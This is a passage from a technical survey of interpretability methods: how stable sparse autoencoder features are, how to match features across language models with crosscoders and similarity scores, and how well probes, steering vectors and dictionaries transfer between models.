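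*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, but the features were not. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B under two rules for matching features. The looser rule requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings pick the same partner, and the stricter one is Paulo and Belrose's.

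| SAE type | Tokens | Same partner | Same partner, both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features per token instead of the number on each token. At 5 million tokens, the match rate is 67% or 2% depending only on the threshold. The 67% rate, from the looser threshold, overstates the agreement because a feature's best available partner may not be similar to it. In one such pair, a feature for the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions had a partner that responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

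Even the stricter rates may overestimate agreement between independent seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen if the SAEs had been initialized independently.

An SAE with excellent reconstruction can still have features that another run would not find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

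### Does a larger dictionary split features or find new ones?

Match rates fall further when the dictionaries differ in size. Leask and colleagues found that 657 of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, or 43%, had no close match in an SAE with 768 features. Some of these captured information the smaller SAE missed, such as a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also reconstructed activations noticeably worse wherever this feature was active.

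Other features in larger SAEs combined several features from smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features and activate two for each coloured shape. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, and activate only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, even though "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

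To see whether features could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each vector. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and several others. The entries resembled the features of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors.

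Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of indivisible features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such "atomic" features may exist and that small SAEs recover only the most common of them. In their model, each representation is a sum of a few atomic directions. They prove that, under certain conditions, a well-trained dictionary with m entries recovers atom i whenever

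pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms less common than the m-th. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test. The guarantee is modest. If the atoms' frequencies fall with the square of their rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms it is certain to recover.

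The theory predicts that features in a small SAE should persist in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In SAEs with 4,096 entries, 73% of the features for one model and 69% for the other had a match above 0.7 in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal components from the same datasets had at most 15% in common, but this is a weak comparison because each component must be at right angles to all the others.

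These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. A large dictionary can keep most of a small one's features and still fill its many extra entries differently with each seed. Their 30% of 131,000 features is about 39,000, while 42% of 32,768 is about 14,000. This comparison is rough because the networks differ, but the number of shared features can grow even as the percentage falls.

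Peng and colleagues also attribute features like "Einstein" to dictionaries with too few entries, or too few active at once, which merge atoms that often occur together. In one model, a feature for text beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, because narrower features for "ab", "ap" and similar prefixes took over. In the largest dictionaries, the general feature recovered and the narrower ones remained. The drop in accuracy disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features per input as the largest.

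Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had only about 35 to 44 active features per token at every size, so tight sparsity may have caused some of the combinations they found. Testing this would require repeating the experiment on GPT-2 with looser sparsity, since Peng and colleagues did not study the residual streams of language models.

### Arbitrary axes or a stable core

Half of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs reappeared in almost every independent run, and those features accounted for most of the reconstruction. This overlap would be unexpected if an SAE's features were an arbitrary choice of axes. The results fit a stable core with an unstable fringe better, provided that the boundary is gradual and moves with the size and type of the SAE. Within the fringe, the choice of axes may still be arbitrary, because SAEs trained from different seeds seem to divide the same region in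 different ways.

A feature can be stable across seeds even if the network doesn't use it. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time, apart from their signs, as long as their variances differ. Its same-network match rate is therefore 100%, yet few researchers would call every principal component a feature. A stable result doesn't depend on the seed, but it may still depend on the method's biases.

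Instability does not prove that a feature is false, either. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 entries on synthetic data made from 80 known features. The SAEs recovered the known features with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between SAEs was only 0.77 because different runs used their spare entries differently. With 800 known features and only 80 entries, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Agreement can therefore be low when the dictionary is either too large or too small.

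How often a feature fires affects how well it matches across seeds, in both the synthetic and the real data. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the rarest features had an average matched cosine of 0.51 across seeds, compared with 0.96 for the most common. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern: many unmatched features fired more often than features that appeared in every seed. An SAE from a single seed is still least dependable for rare features.

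This unevenness also complicates using the same-network rate as a reference. Suppose half of a network's SAE features reappear with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, so the same-network rate is 0.50. Suppose also that a second network has all the features in the first half and none in the second. The rate between the networks is then 0.45, or 90% of the reference, even though the second network lacks half the features.

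Calculating the rates separately for stable and unstable features avoids this error. For the stable half, the rate between networks and the reference rate are both 0.9, which is good evidence that the networks share those features. For the unstable half, the rate between networks is 0 and the reference rate is 0.1. This difference is detectable across enough features, but a missing match for a single unstable feature is almost no evidence that the second network lacks it.

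## Matching SAE features between different networks

Separately trained networks have different coordinates, so researchers cannot compare their SAEs' decoder vectors directly. They can train an SAE on each network and then match the features by comparing which inputs activate them, but separately trained SAEs learn different features even on the same network. Alternatively, they can train a single dictionary on both networks, in which each feature has a separate decoder vector for each network. This removes the matching step, but the loss function influences which features look shared.

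### Why decoder vectors do not line up

The cosine between decoder vectors from two networks is undefined if the networks have different widths. Even when the widths are equal, it should be close to chance for identical features. In 512 dimensions, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. The highest of 4,096 such cosines is typically about 0.16, which is 3.6 standard deviations above zero. Two networks with the same features but unrelated axes would therefore have best-match cosines below 0.2.

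*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared Pythia-70m models trained from nine different seeds and found that the average best-match cosine between their SAEs was 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. Yet the Procrustes rotation that best aligned two models' 512-dimensional residual-stream activations was statistically indistinguishable from a random one, which should have left the cosines near 0.16. Both results can hold only if something other than the networks aligned the decoder vectors. SAEs that started from the same random dictionary and changed little during training would produce this pattern, and so little change is plausible because the text for training and evaluating them came to only about 65,000 tokens. McCann does not report how the SAEs were initialised, so this explanation is unconfirmed, but the cosines are not good evidence of shared features. McCann also found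 that one model's SAE reconstructed another's activations well after the rotation. In a small test model, however, SAEs reconstructed Gaussian noise with matching mean and covariance almost as well, so good reconstruction does not show that features match either.

### Pairing features and comparing their geometry

Lan and colleagues avoided raw cosines by pairing features through their activations. They then tested whether the paired features have similar geometry in the two networks. For the Gemma models, the method works as follows:

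1. Run the same 22,500 tokens of web text through both networks and record the activations of every SAE feature.
2. Pair each feature in one SAE with the most strongly correlated feature in the other.
3. Drop pairs that respond strongly to punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding. Also drop pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features have the same partner.
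4. Put the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs into two matrices, with partners in matching rows, and compare the matrices.
5. Shuffle the pairs and repeat the comparison to find the chance level.

Each row is now a feature, whereas in the earlier sections each row was an input. The comparison uses two scores, SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA lists the distance between every pair of decoder vectors within each SAE, then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists. The RSA score is high if, for example, the features for "king" and "queen" are close together in both SAEs while "king" and "rain" are far apart in both.

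For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both are far above chance, so the paired features have related geometry.

However, the SVCCA score covers less of that geometry than it seems to. The decoder vectors have 2,304 dimensions in one model and 3,584 in the other, and at most about 30% of each SAE's 16,384 features survived the filters. With so few pairs, CCA on all the directions would find some perfect correlations by chance. A chance score of 0.009 is therefore possible only if the truncation step left very few directions.

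Results for smaller groups of features suggest that it left just one. Two unrelated lists of N numbers have a correlation whose average size is about √(2/(πN)). The shuffled scores that Lan and colleagues report for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m match this formula almost exactly:

| Topic of the features | Pairs | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | √(2/(πN)) | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
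| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

If so, the 0.70 for Gemma means paired features have similar positions along the main direction of variation in each dictionary. It gives little information about the thousands of other directions.

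RSA uses all the distances, which helps explain why it is so much lower. A low value is partly expected because most decoder vectors in a wide layer are nearly the same distance apart, so small differences decide how the distances rank. Even Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version had an RSA of only 0.25, with an SVCCA of 0.84. Compared with that, an RSA of 0.195 between two separately trained models of different sizes is fairly high.

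### What the filters remove

The filters typically kept about 20% of the pairs, and between 10% and 30% in most of these comparisons. For the Pythia layers in the table, whose SAEs had 32,768 features each, the filters on tokens left 8,170 pairs, and removing those with shared partners left 4,796, or 15%. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, only 7% of the pairs remained, with an SVCCA of 0.3.

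The filters can change the scores considerably. For two SAEs trained on the same one-layer story-writing model, dropping pairs that responded to full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while dropping pairs that responded to seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. In one comparison between Pythia models, removing the shared partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

Lan and colleagues give a reasonable argument for excluding punctuation. By the middle layers, the activations at an exclamation mark also carry information about the words before it. One feature may fire there because the sentence contains a name and another because it mentions eating, so matching features on a small sample of text could pair them by mistake.

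Requiring matched features to respond most strongly to the same token favors pairs that already agree. These pairs are more likely to be true matches, and also more likely to be simple features that one word can identify. Shuffling the surviving pairs does not correct for this selection, because the shuffled set contains the same easily matched features. The result therefore supports a claim only about a selected minority of features. The 20% survival rate is also not an estimate of how many features the networks share, because the filters discard some features for reasons unrelated to sharing.

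The text sample was also small. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would appear about twice in 22,500 tokens, too seldom for a reliable correlation. Using 90,000 tokens for the Pythia models gave similar scores overall, but such a feature would still appear only about nine times.

Poorly trained SAEs can also hide similarity between networks. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on Pythia-70m from different seeds, using 100 million tokens instead of the 8.2 billion used for the public SAEs. SVCCA between the same layers averaged only 0.376 even though both SAEs came from the same network, so a score this low between two different networks would not be evidence that they differ.

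### Transformers and Mamba

Wang and colleagues measured how well individual features match across architectures, without comparing their geometry. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and carries information forward in a running state. The two models share a training dataset and tokenizer. The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 blocks and each of Mamba's 24. For each Pythia feature, they found the highest correlation between its activations and those of any feature in any Mamba layer over a million tokens.

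They also ran the same search within one architecture, which separates the effects of the SAE, the seed and the architecture:

| Where the matches come from | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAE with the same sparsity | about 0.2 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score already appears in the first row, the same-network reference. Changing the network's seed lowers the average by a further 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only another 0.044. Mamba's extra layers doubled the number of candidate features, which may have raised its score slightly.

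Wang and colleagues subtracted each feature's best correlation in the other Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. For more than 60% of features, the difference was less than 0.05 in either direction, and for 90% it lay between −0.23 and 0.07. This comparison accounts better for complex features, which can correlate weakly even when both models have them. Because of these weak correlations, the team could not confirm that any feature was specific to one architecture.

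Matched features also appeared at similar relative depths. The best match for a feature in Pythia's layer 4 was most often near Mamba's layer 8. Neurons matched much more weakly, with an average best correlation of 0.291.

Wang and colleagues went beyond correlations for one ability, continuing a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B and A appears again, both models tend to predict B. In transformers, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses these marks to find what followed A. To find the equivalent in Mamba, the team replaced activations along selected paths with activations from an altered text and measured how far the score for B fell. Mamba uses much the same algorithm. It combines A and B mainly in layer 17 and stores the result in its running state, one token later than necessary. This is causal evidence of a shared mechanism,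 but the experiment replaced whole components and did not test whether matched SAE features have the same effects.

### Would an untrained network match too?

More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. These features mostly respond to single tokens, and SAEs can also find single-token features in untrained networks. The random SAE in the table does not test for this because its features are not fitted to the text.

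Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. By automated measures, the features were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, though they tended to respond to specific tokens rather than abstract ideas. The paper suggests that such simple features can come from the sparsity of text itself, since each word occurs in only a small share of positions. An interpretable SAE feature is therefore not necessarily something the network learned.

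Lan and colleagues applied this control to Pythia-70m. They randomised every layer except the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and compared this model with the trained one. SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, and only 1% of pairs passed the filters. They concluded that their method detects structure in the network and not just in the text.

The control has two weaknesses. Its SAEs came from the same short training runs that gave 0.376 for two seeds, and the filters kept only 2% to 4% of pairs even when SAEs were trained this way on ordinary networks. It also compares a trained network with an untrained one. Measuring how much similarity the text alone produces would require comparing SAEs from two networks with independent random weights, using the same filters.

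Researchers can also apply the control to individual features. Suppose a feature in network A has a correlation of 0.95 with its best match in trained network B and 0.93 with its best match in an untrained copy of B. The match in trained B then shows almost nothing about what B learned. A sarcasm feature with correlations of 0.60 and 0.10 would be much better evidence, even though its match in trained B is weaker.

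### Training one dictionary on several networks

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which learns one list of features for several networks or layers. For networks A and B, its encoder reads both networks' activations on the same input and computes a single activation fⱼ for each feature j. Separate decoder vectors then reconstruct each network's activations:

ĥᴬ = bᴬ + Σⱼ fⱼdⱼᴬ and ĥᴮ = bᴮ + Σⱼ fⱼdⱼᴮ.

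The original version minimises

‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The vectors dⱼᴬ and dⱼᴮ need not point the same way or even have the same length, so different coordinates are not a problem. If a feature has no use in A, the penalty pushes dⱼᴬ towards zero. Researchers therefore classify features by

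Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼᴮ‖ − ‖dⱼᴬ‖) / max(‖dⱼᴬ‖, ‖dⱼᴮ‖)],

which is 0 for a feature found only in A, 0.5 for one with equal norms and 1 for one found only in B.

This classification assumes that activations in the two networks have a similar scale. If every activation in B is ten times as large as in A, a feature that is equally important in both has Δ = 0.95 and seems to belong to B alone. Rescaling each network's activations before training removes this problem.

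Universal SAEs, which Thasarathan and colleagues proposed in 2025, use a shared list of features in a different way. Each network has its own encoder and decoder. At each training step, the method picks one network i, computes the feature activations Zᵢ from that network alone, and uses them to reconstruct the activation matrices of all the networks:

loss = Σₘ ‖Rₘ − ZᵢDₘ‖,

where Rₘ is the centred activation matrix of network m and Dₘ is its dictionary. A limit on the number of active features keeps Zᵢ sparse.

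When a universal SAE is trained, a feature is useful in most training steps only if every network's encoder can detect it. A crosscoder feature only needs to be detectable from the networks' combined activations. Universal SAEs are therefore better suited to finding what networks have in common, and crosscoders to finding differences. Because training a universal SAE discourages private features, finding few of them is weak evidence that the networks have few.

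### When a shared feature looks exclusive

Researchers often use crosscoders for model diffing, the search for what fine-tuning has changed in a model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. It identifies two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model.

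The first is **complete shrinkage**. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model whenever it fires. For a true strength s, training the crosscoder minimises (s − r)² + λr, where r is the reconstructed strength. The minimum is at r = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the reconstructed strengths are 0.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so Δ is 1 instead of the correct 0.75. The feature's contribution to the base model ends up in that model's reconstruction error.

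The second is **latent decoupling**, in which the crosscoder represents a shared feature separately in each model. Suppose both models represent a concept with strength 1. The crosscoder can use one shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1, giving a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. Or it can use a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that fire on the same tokens, giving a penalty of λ + λ = 2λ. The loss is the same, so it doesn't favour the shared feature, which is the correct description.

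To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took the decoder vector of each chat-only feature and measured how well it explained the base model's activations. They looked for the factor β that minimises Σ‖βfⱼdⱼ − h‖² over many inputs, where h is a model's activation vector. The solution is

β = Σ fⱼ(dⱼ · h) / Σ fⱼ²‖dⱼ‖².

The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is near 0 for a truly chat-specific feature and near 1 for one that both models share equally. Replacing h with the reconstruction errors tests for complete shrinkage, and replacing it with the reconstructions tests for latent decoupling.

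Most of the 3,176 features classified as chat-only in the original crosscoder failed these tests. Some had a cosine of 1 between their decoder vector and that of a base-only feature. Before these tests, the histogram of Δ had suggested a clean division between the models, with separate base-only, shared and chat-only groups.

A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, removed most of the problem. Across a batch of n inputs, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the nk largest values of fⱼ(‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖), with no penalty on decoder norms. Splitting a shared feature therefore uses two of the nk places instead of one. This crosscoder labelled fewer features as chat-only, but most of them passed both tests.

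Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features mattered to behaviour. They added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ into a higher and a lower half. Over the first nine tokens measured in each reply, adding the higher half closed 50% of the gap in predictions, while adding the lower half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, features with higher Δ did no better than those with lower Δ. The BatchTopK features included several for refusing requests and one for false statements by the user.

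Even so, a crosscoder can miss changes that affect behaviour. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap over those nine tokens but only 59% over full replies. Over full replies, adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap.

Later work tests crosscoders on fine-tuned models whose changes are known in advance. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that its version found at least one feature with a causal effect in all ten such models. The paper calls this a method-level false-positive rate of 0%, but that figure is the share of models in which the method found nothing useful, and it does not measure how many of the flagged features were irrelevant.

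### When an exclusive feature looks shared

The opposite error is also possible, because a crosscoder feature has only one activation for both networks. Suppose network A distinguishes poodles from other dogs, while network B represents only dogs in general. To keep the number of active features low, the crosscoder may activate a "poodle" feature instead of its general "dog" feature on texts about poodles. The poodle feature's best decoder vector for B is then B's direction for dogs. Both decoder vectors have substantial length, so Δ is near 0.5 and the poodle feature looks shared, even though B does not represent poodles separately from other dogs.

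Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an older one that now fires on different inputs. Wang and colleagues warn that two networks can have the same feature but respond most strongly to different examples. The crosscoder's single shared activation then fits neither network well, and it may split the concept into two features that each appear exclusive to one network.

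Encoding each network separately can expose some of these errors. In the poodle example, one could train a small readout to predict the crosscoder's poodle activation from B alone, then test it on new texts about several breeds. If B represents dogs but not their breeds, the readout will also respond to beagles. The test texts must include other breeds because the two networks would seem to agree perfectly if every dog in them were a poodle.

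The check for exclusive features has to be adapted for independently trained networks. Minder and colleagues could apply the chat model's decoder vector to the base model because fine-tuning starts from the base model's coordinates. In a separately trained network, the same vector points in an arbitrary direction. Researchers can instead regress the other network's activations on fⱼ to find the best direction for the feature in that network, then measure how much variance this direction explains on new inputs. If it explains some, the other network contains something correlated with the feature, though possibly a concept as broad as "dog".

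## Transferring probes, steering vectors and dictionaries

A transfer test measures how well a tool built on one network (the source) works on another (the target). The tool may be a probe, an SAE dictionary or a steering vector, which is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. A similarity score such as CKA can stay high even if the target lacks the one direction a probe uses. A transfer test of that probe depends on the direction, and directly measures how much worse the probe performs on the target.

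### Scoring a transferred probe

Most studies of probe transfer report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive examples that a probe flags against the share of negative examples that it flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half.

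Suppose a probe gives three unsafe replies scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two safe replies scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The unsafe reply has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one unsafe and one safe reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a result far below 50% means the probe ranks examples backwards.

A transferred probe's AUROC means little without the score of a probe trained on the target itself. The share of above-chance performance that survives is

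retention = (transferred AUROC − 50) / (AUROC of the target's own probe − 50).

Suppose a transferred probe scores 60 on a task where chance is 50. It retains a quarter of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe if that probe scores 90, but five sixths if it scores 62.

### Three ways to reach the target

**Direct transfer** applies a probe, steering vector or dictionary to another network unchanged. It requires the two layers to have the same width and shared coordinates, but separately trained networks don't share coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried it on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 4,096 units. The average AUROC was 49.7 for probes for unsafe replies and 48.0 for probes for trivia questions, where chance is 50. Individual trivia scores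 ranged from 20 to 70, as expected if a probe's direction has an arbitrary meaning in the other model.

Direct transfer works better between a model and its fine-tuned version, which inherits the original coordinates. Even then, Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes for unsafe prompts lost about 5 to 10 points of AUROC after two Qwen2.5 models received brief safety training.

**A fitted map** translates activations from one network's coordinates to another's. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs and fit the map to the paired activations. To use a probe trained on the source network, they map the target network's activations into the source's coordinates. They map steering vectors the other way, from source to target.

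**Shared anchors** replace an input's coordinates in each network with its distances to a fixed set of examples, and the probe uses those distances.

| Route | What the target must supply | What researchers fit for each new target |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | Activations in the source's coordinates | Nothing |
| Fitted map | Activations on a large set of inputs that the source has also processed | A map for that pair of networks |
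| Shared anchors | Activations on a few hundred anchor examples | Nothing |

These methods all need access to the target model's internal activations, but they need labelled examples from it only to check whether the tool still works.

### Describing an input by its distances to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, introduced the anchor method. If x is the activation vector of an input and a₁ to a_K are those of the K anchors in the same network, the relative representation is

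r(x) = [cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_K)].

Suppose the anchors are a refund request, a poem and a weather report. The activation for a customer complaint might have cosine similarities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 with the anchors' activations. A second network with the same geometry would give the same three numbers, even if its layers were twice as wide. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a layer's activations doesn't change the similarities, but shifting all the activations does, so the method works best on activations centred around zero.

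The method therefore assumes that the networks share their geometry. Moschella and colleagues tested this assumption on FastText and Word2Vec, two systems that assign vectors to English words and had learned from different texts. They converted the vectors for about 20,000 words to relative coordinates using 300 anchor words. In the original coordinates, a word's ten nearest neighbours in one system did not overlap with its ten in the other. In the relative coordinates, the two sets had a Jaccard similarity of 0.34 to 0.39, or about five or six shared neighbours out of ten. The geometries were similar enough that a word's closest match in the other system was usually the word itself.

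If the later part of a network is trained on relative representations, it can also take them as input from a different encoder. Moschella and colleagues joined separately trained networks this way without training a stitching layer.

### Affine maps between small and large models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used fitted maps to transfer probes, steering vectors and dictionaries between language models. They worked with three pairs of models, each from a single family with a shared tokenizer: Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

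For each pair, they fitted one affine map from the smaller model's activations up to the larger model's, and another back down. The upward map takes an activation vector h in the smaller model to hP↑ + b↑, where P↑ is a matrix and b↑ an offset. Two of the four terms in the training loss measured how far each map's output was from the target model's real activations on the same token. The other two measured how much an activation changed after passing through both maps in turn. They fitted the maps on about 180,000 web texts, without labels, and used SVCCA to choose which layer of the larger model to pair with a given layer of the smaller one.

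They first used the maps for stitching. The table gives the loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better:

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe this performance as close to that of the original models. That description is fair for the GPT-2 pair, where the small model's early layers combined with the medium model's late layers did as well as the small model alone. In the other two pairs, every combination did worse than the smaller model alone. The maps were trained only to match activations, so there was little chance for them to learn the task itself.

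**Dictionaries.** To use the smaller model's SAE on the larger model, one can map an activation down, run the SAE and map its reconstruction back up. Both maps are affine, so these steps combine into a single SAE for the larger model, in which each decoder vector d becomes dP↑. Without further training, the share of unexplained variance rose from 17% to 52% for Pythia, from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 21% to 42% for Gemma 2. This is partly because the transferred decoder vectors cannot span more dimensions than the smaller model has, which for Pythia is 512 of the larger model's 768.

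The transferred SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, it cut the compute needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30% to 50%, and fitting the maps took about 1% of the compute of a full SAE training run. But this is a net saving only if researchers already have, or also want, an SAE for the smaller model, because training that SAE took 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 6 × 10¹⁶ for half of a full run on the larger model.

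Features that started from the transferred SAE also moved less during training than features that started from random directions. Any agreement between the two models' final dictionaries may therefore come partly from the starting point, as it does when two SAEs share a seed.

**Probes.** Chen and colleagues transferred probes that used between one and 50 SAE features from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, and tested them on eight classification datasets. On most datasets, the transferred probes did clearly better than probes on random features, but they did badly at classifying programming code and identifying languages. Retraining the probes on the larger model with the same features made them perform almost as well as probes built on that model's own SAE. The transferred features evidently contained the information, but the original probes' weights did not suit the larger model.

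**Steering vectors.** For each of 20 European languages, the team computed a vector from the difference between average activations on that language and on English. They then measured how often Gemma 2 replied in the language to 163 English prompts. Some results for the 9B model were:

| Language | 9B model's own vector | Vector transferred from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
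| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Languages that were more common in the web texts tended to transfer better. The 9B model has a direction that produces Greek, so the Greek failure must come from the transfer. A map fitted mainly on English was unlikely to get that direction right. In French, the model's own vector failed, so its score is not an upper bound for the transferred vector. The same was true of Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. Chen and colleagues summarise each language by dividing the transferred score by the native one and capping the ratio at 1, which counts these four languages as perfect transfers.

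Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that the maps handled the chat format's special tokens badly because these tokens do not occur in ordinary web text.

To separate structural features from semantic ones, the team had a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classified a feature as structural if it was active in every version and as semantic otherwise. They measured transfer by correlating Bricken and colleagues' combined measure, activation times logit weight, between the two models. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly, a split that an average over all features would hide.

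A few features kept a known function after transfer. Two that regulate GPT-2 small's certainty about the next token retained the geometric signs of that role in GPT-2 medium. Another, which switches off an attention head, still did so but also appeared to switch on a different head. Checking a transferred tool only for its intended effect could therefore miss new ones.

### Maps across model families

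Models from different families can differ in depth, so it isn't obvious which layers to connect. Most methods pair layers at the same relative depth. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) instead reconstructs each layer from a weighted mixture of all the layers in the other model, with weights that depend on the input. The study fitted a separate map for each of 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using about 1,000 unlabelled prompts.

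One test of the maps used probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions. When the probe came from the deeper of the two models, the AUROC was 69.3, compared with 66.4 for the best alternative. For models of equal depth, it was 68.3, compared with 64.7. When the probe came from the shallower model, the scores were 65.8 and 65.4, too close to show a difference between the methods. Mixing layers helps, but even the best of these probes ranks a wrong answer above a right one only about 69% of the time.

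A small experiment with models of one to three billion parameters gave largely negative results. A topic probe transferred from Llama 3.2 1B to 3B, using a linear map fitted on 10,000 general texts, was 97% accurate, compared with 98.6% for the larger model's own probe. Between Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 71% for topic, 64% for toxicity and no better than guessing for sentiment. The experiment tested probes on no other pair from different families, and the map for this pair had about 3.5 million weights to fit. A map fitted on the topic dataset itself did no better than guessing, so the fitting may have failed even where the models were compatible.

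A map can sometimes transfer the direction for a property that is absent from the texts used to fit it. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) derived a safety direction from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts in a language model, then transferred it to the text encoders of image generators with maps fitted only on harmless prompts. The transferred direction reduced unsafe images about as well as directions learned on the target from unsafe data. Chen and colleagues' map, by contrast, lost the direction for Greek. The results may differ because harmless prompts still vary along the directions that separate violent scenes from peaceful ones, whereas English text hardly varies along the directions specific to Greek.

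### One probe for six language models

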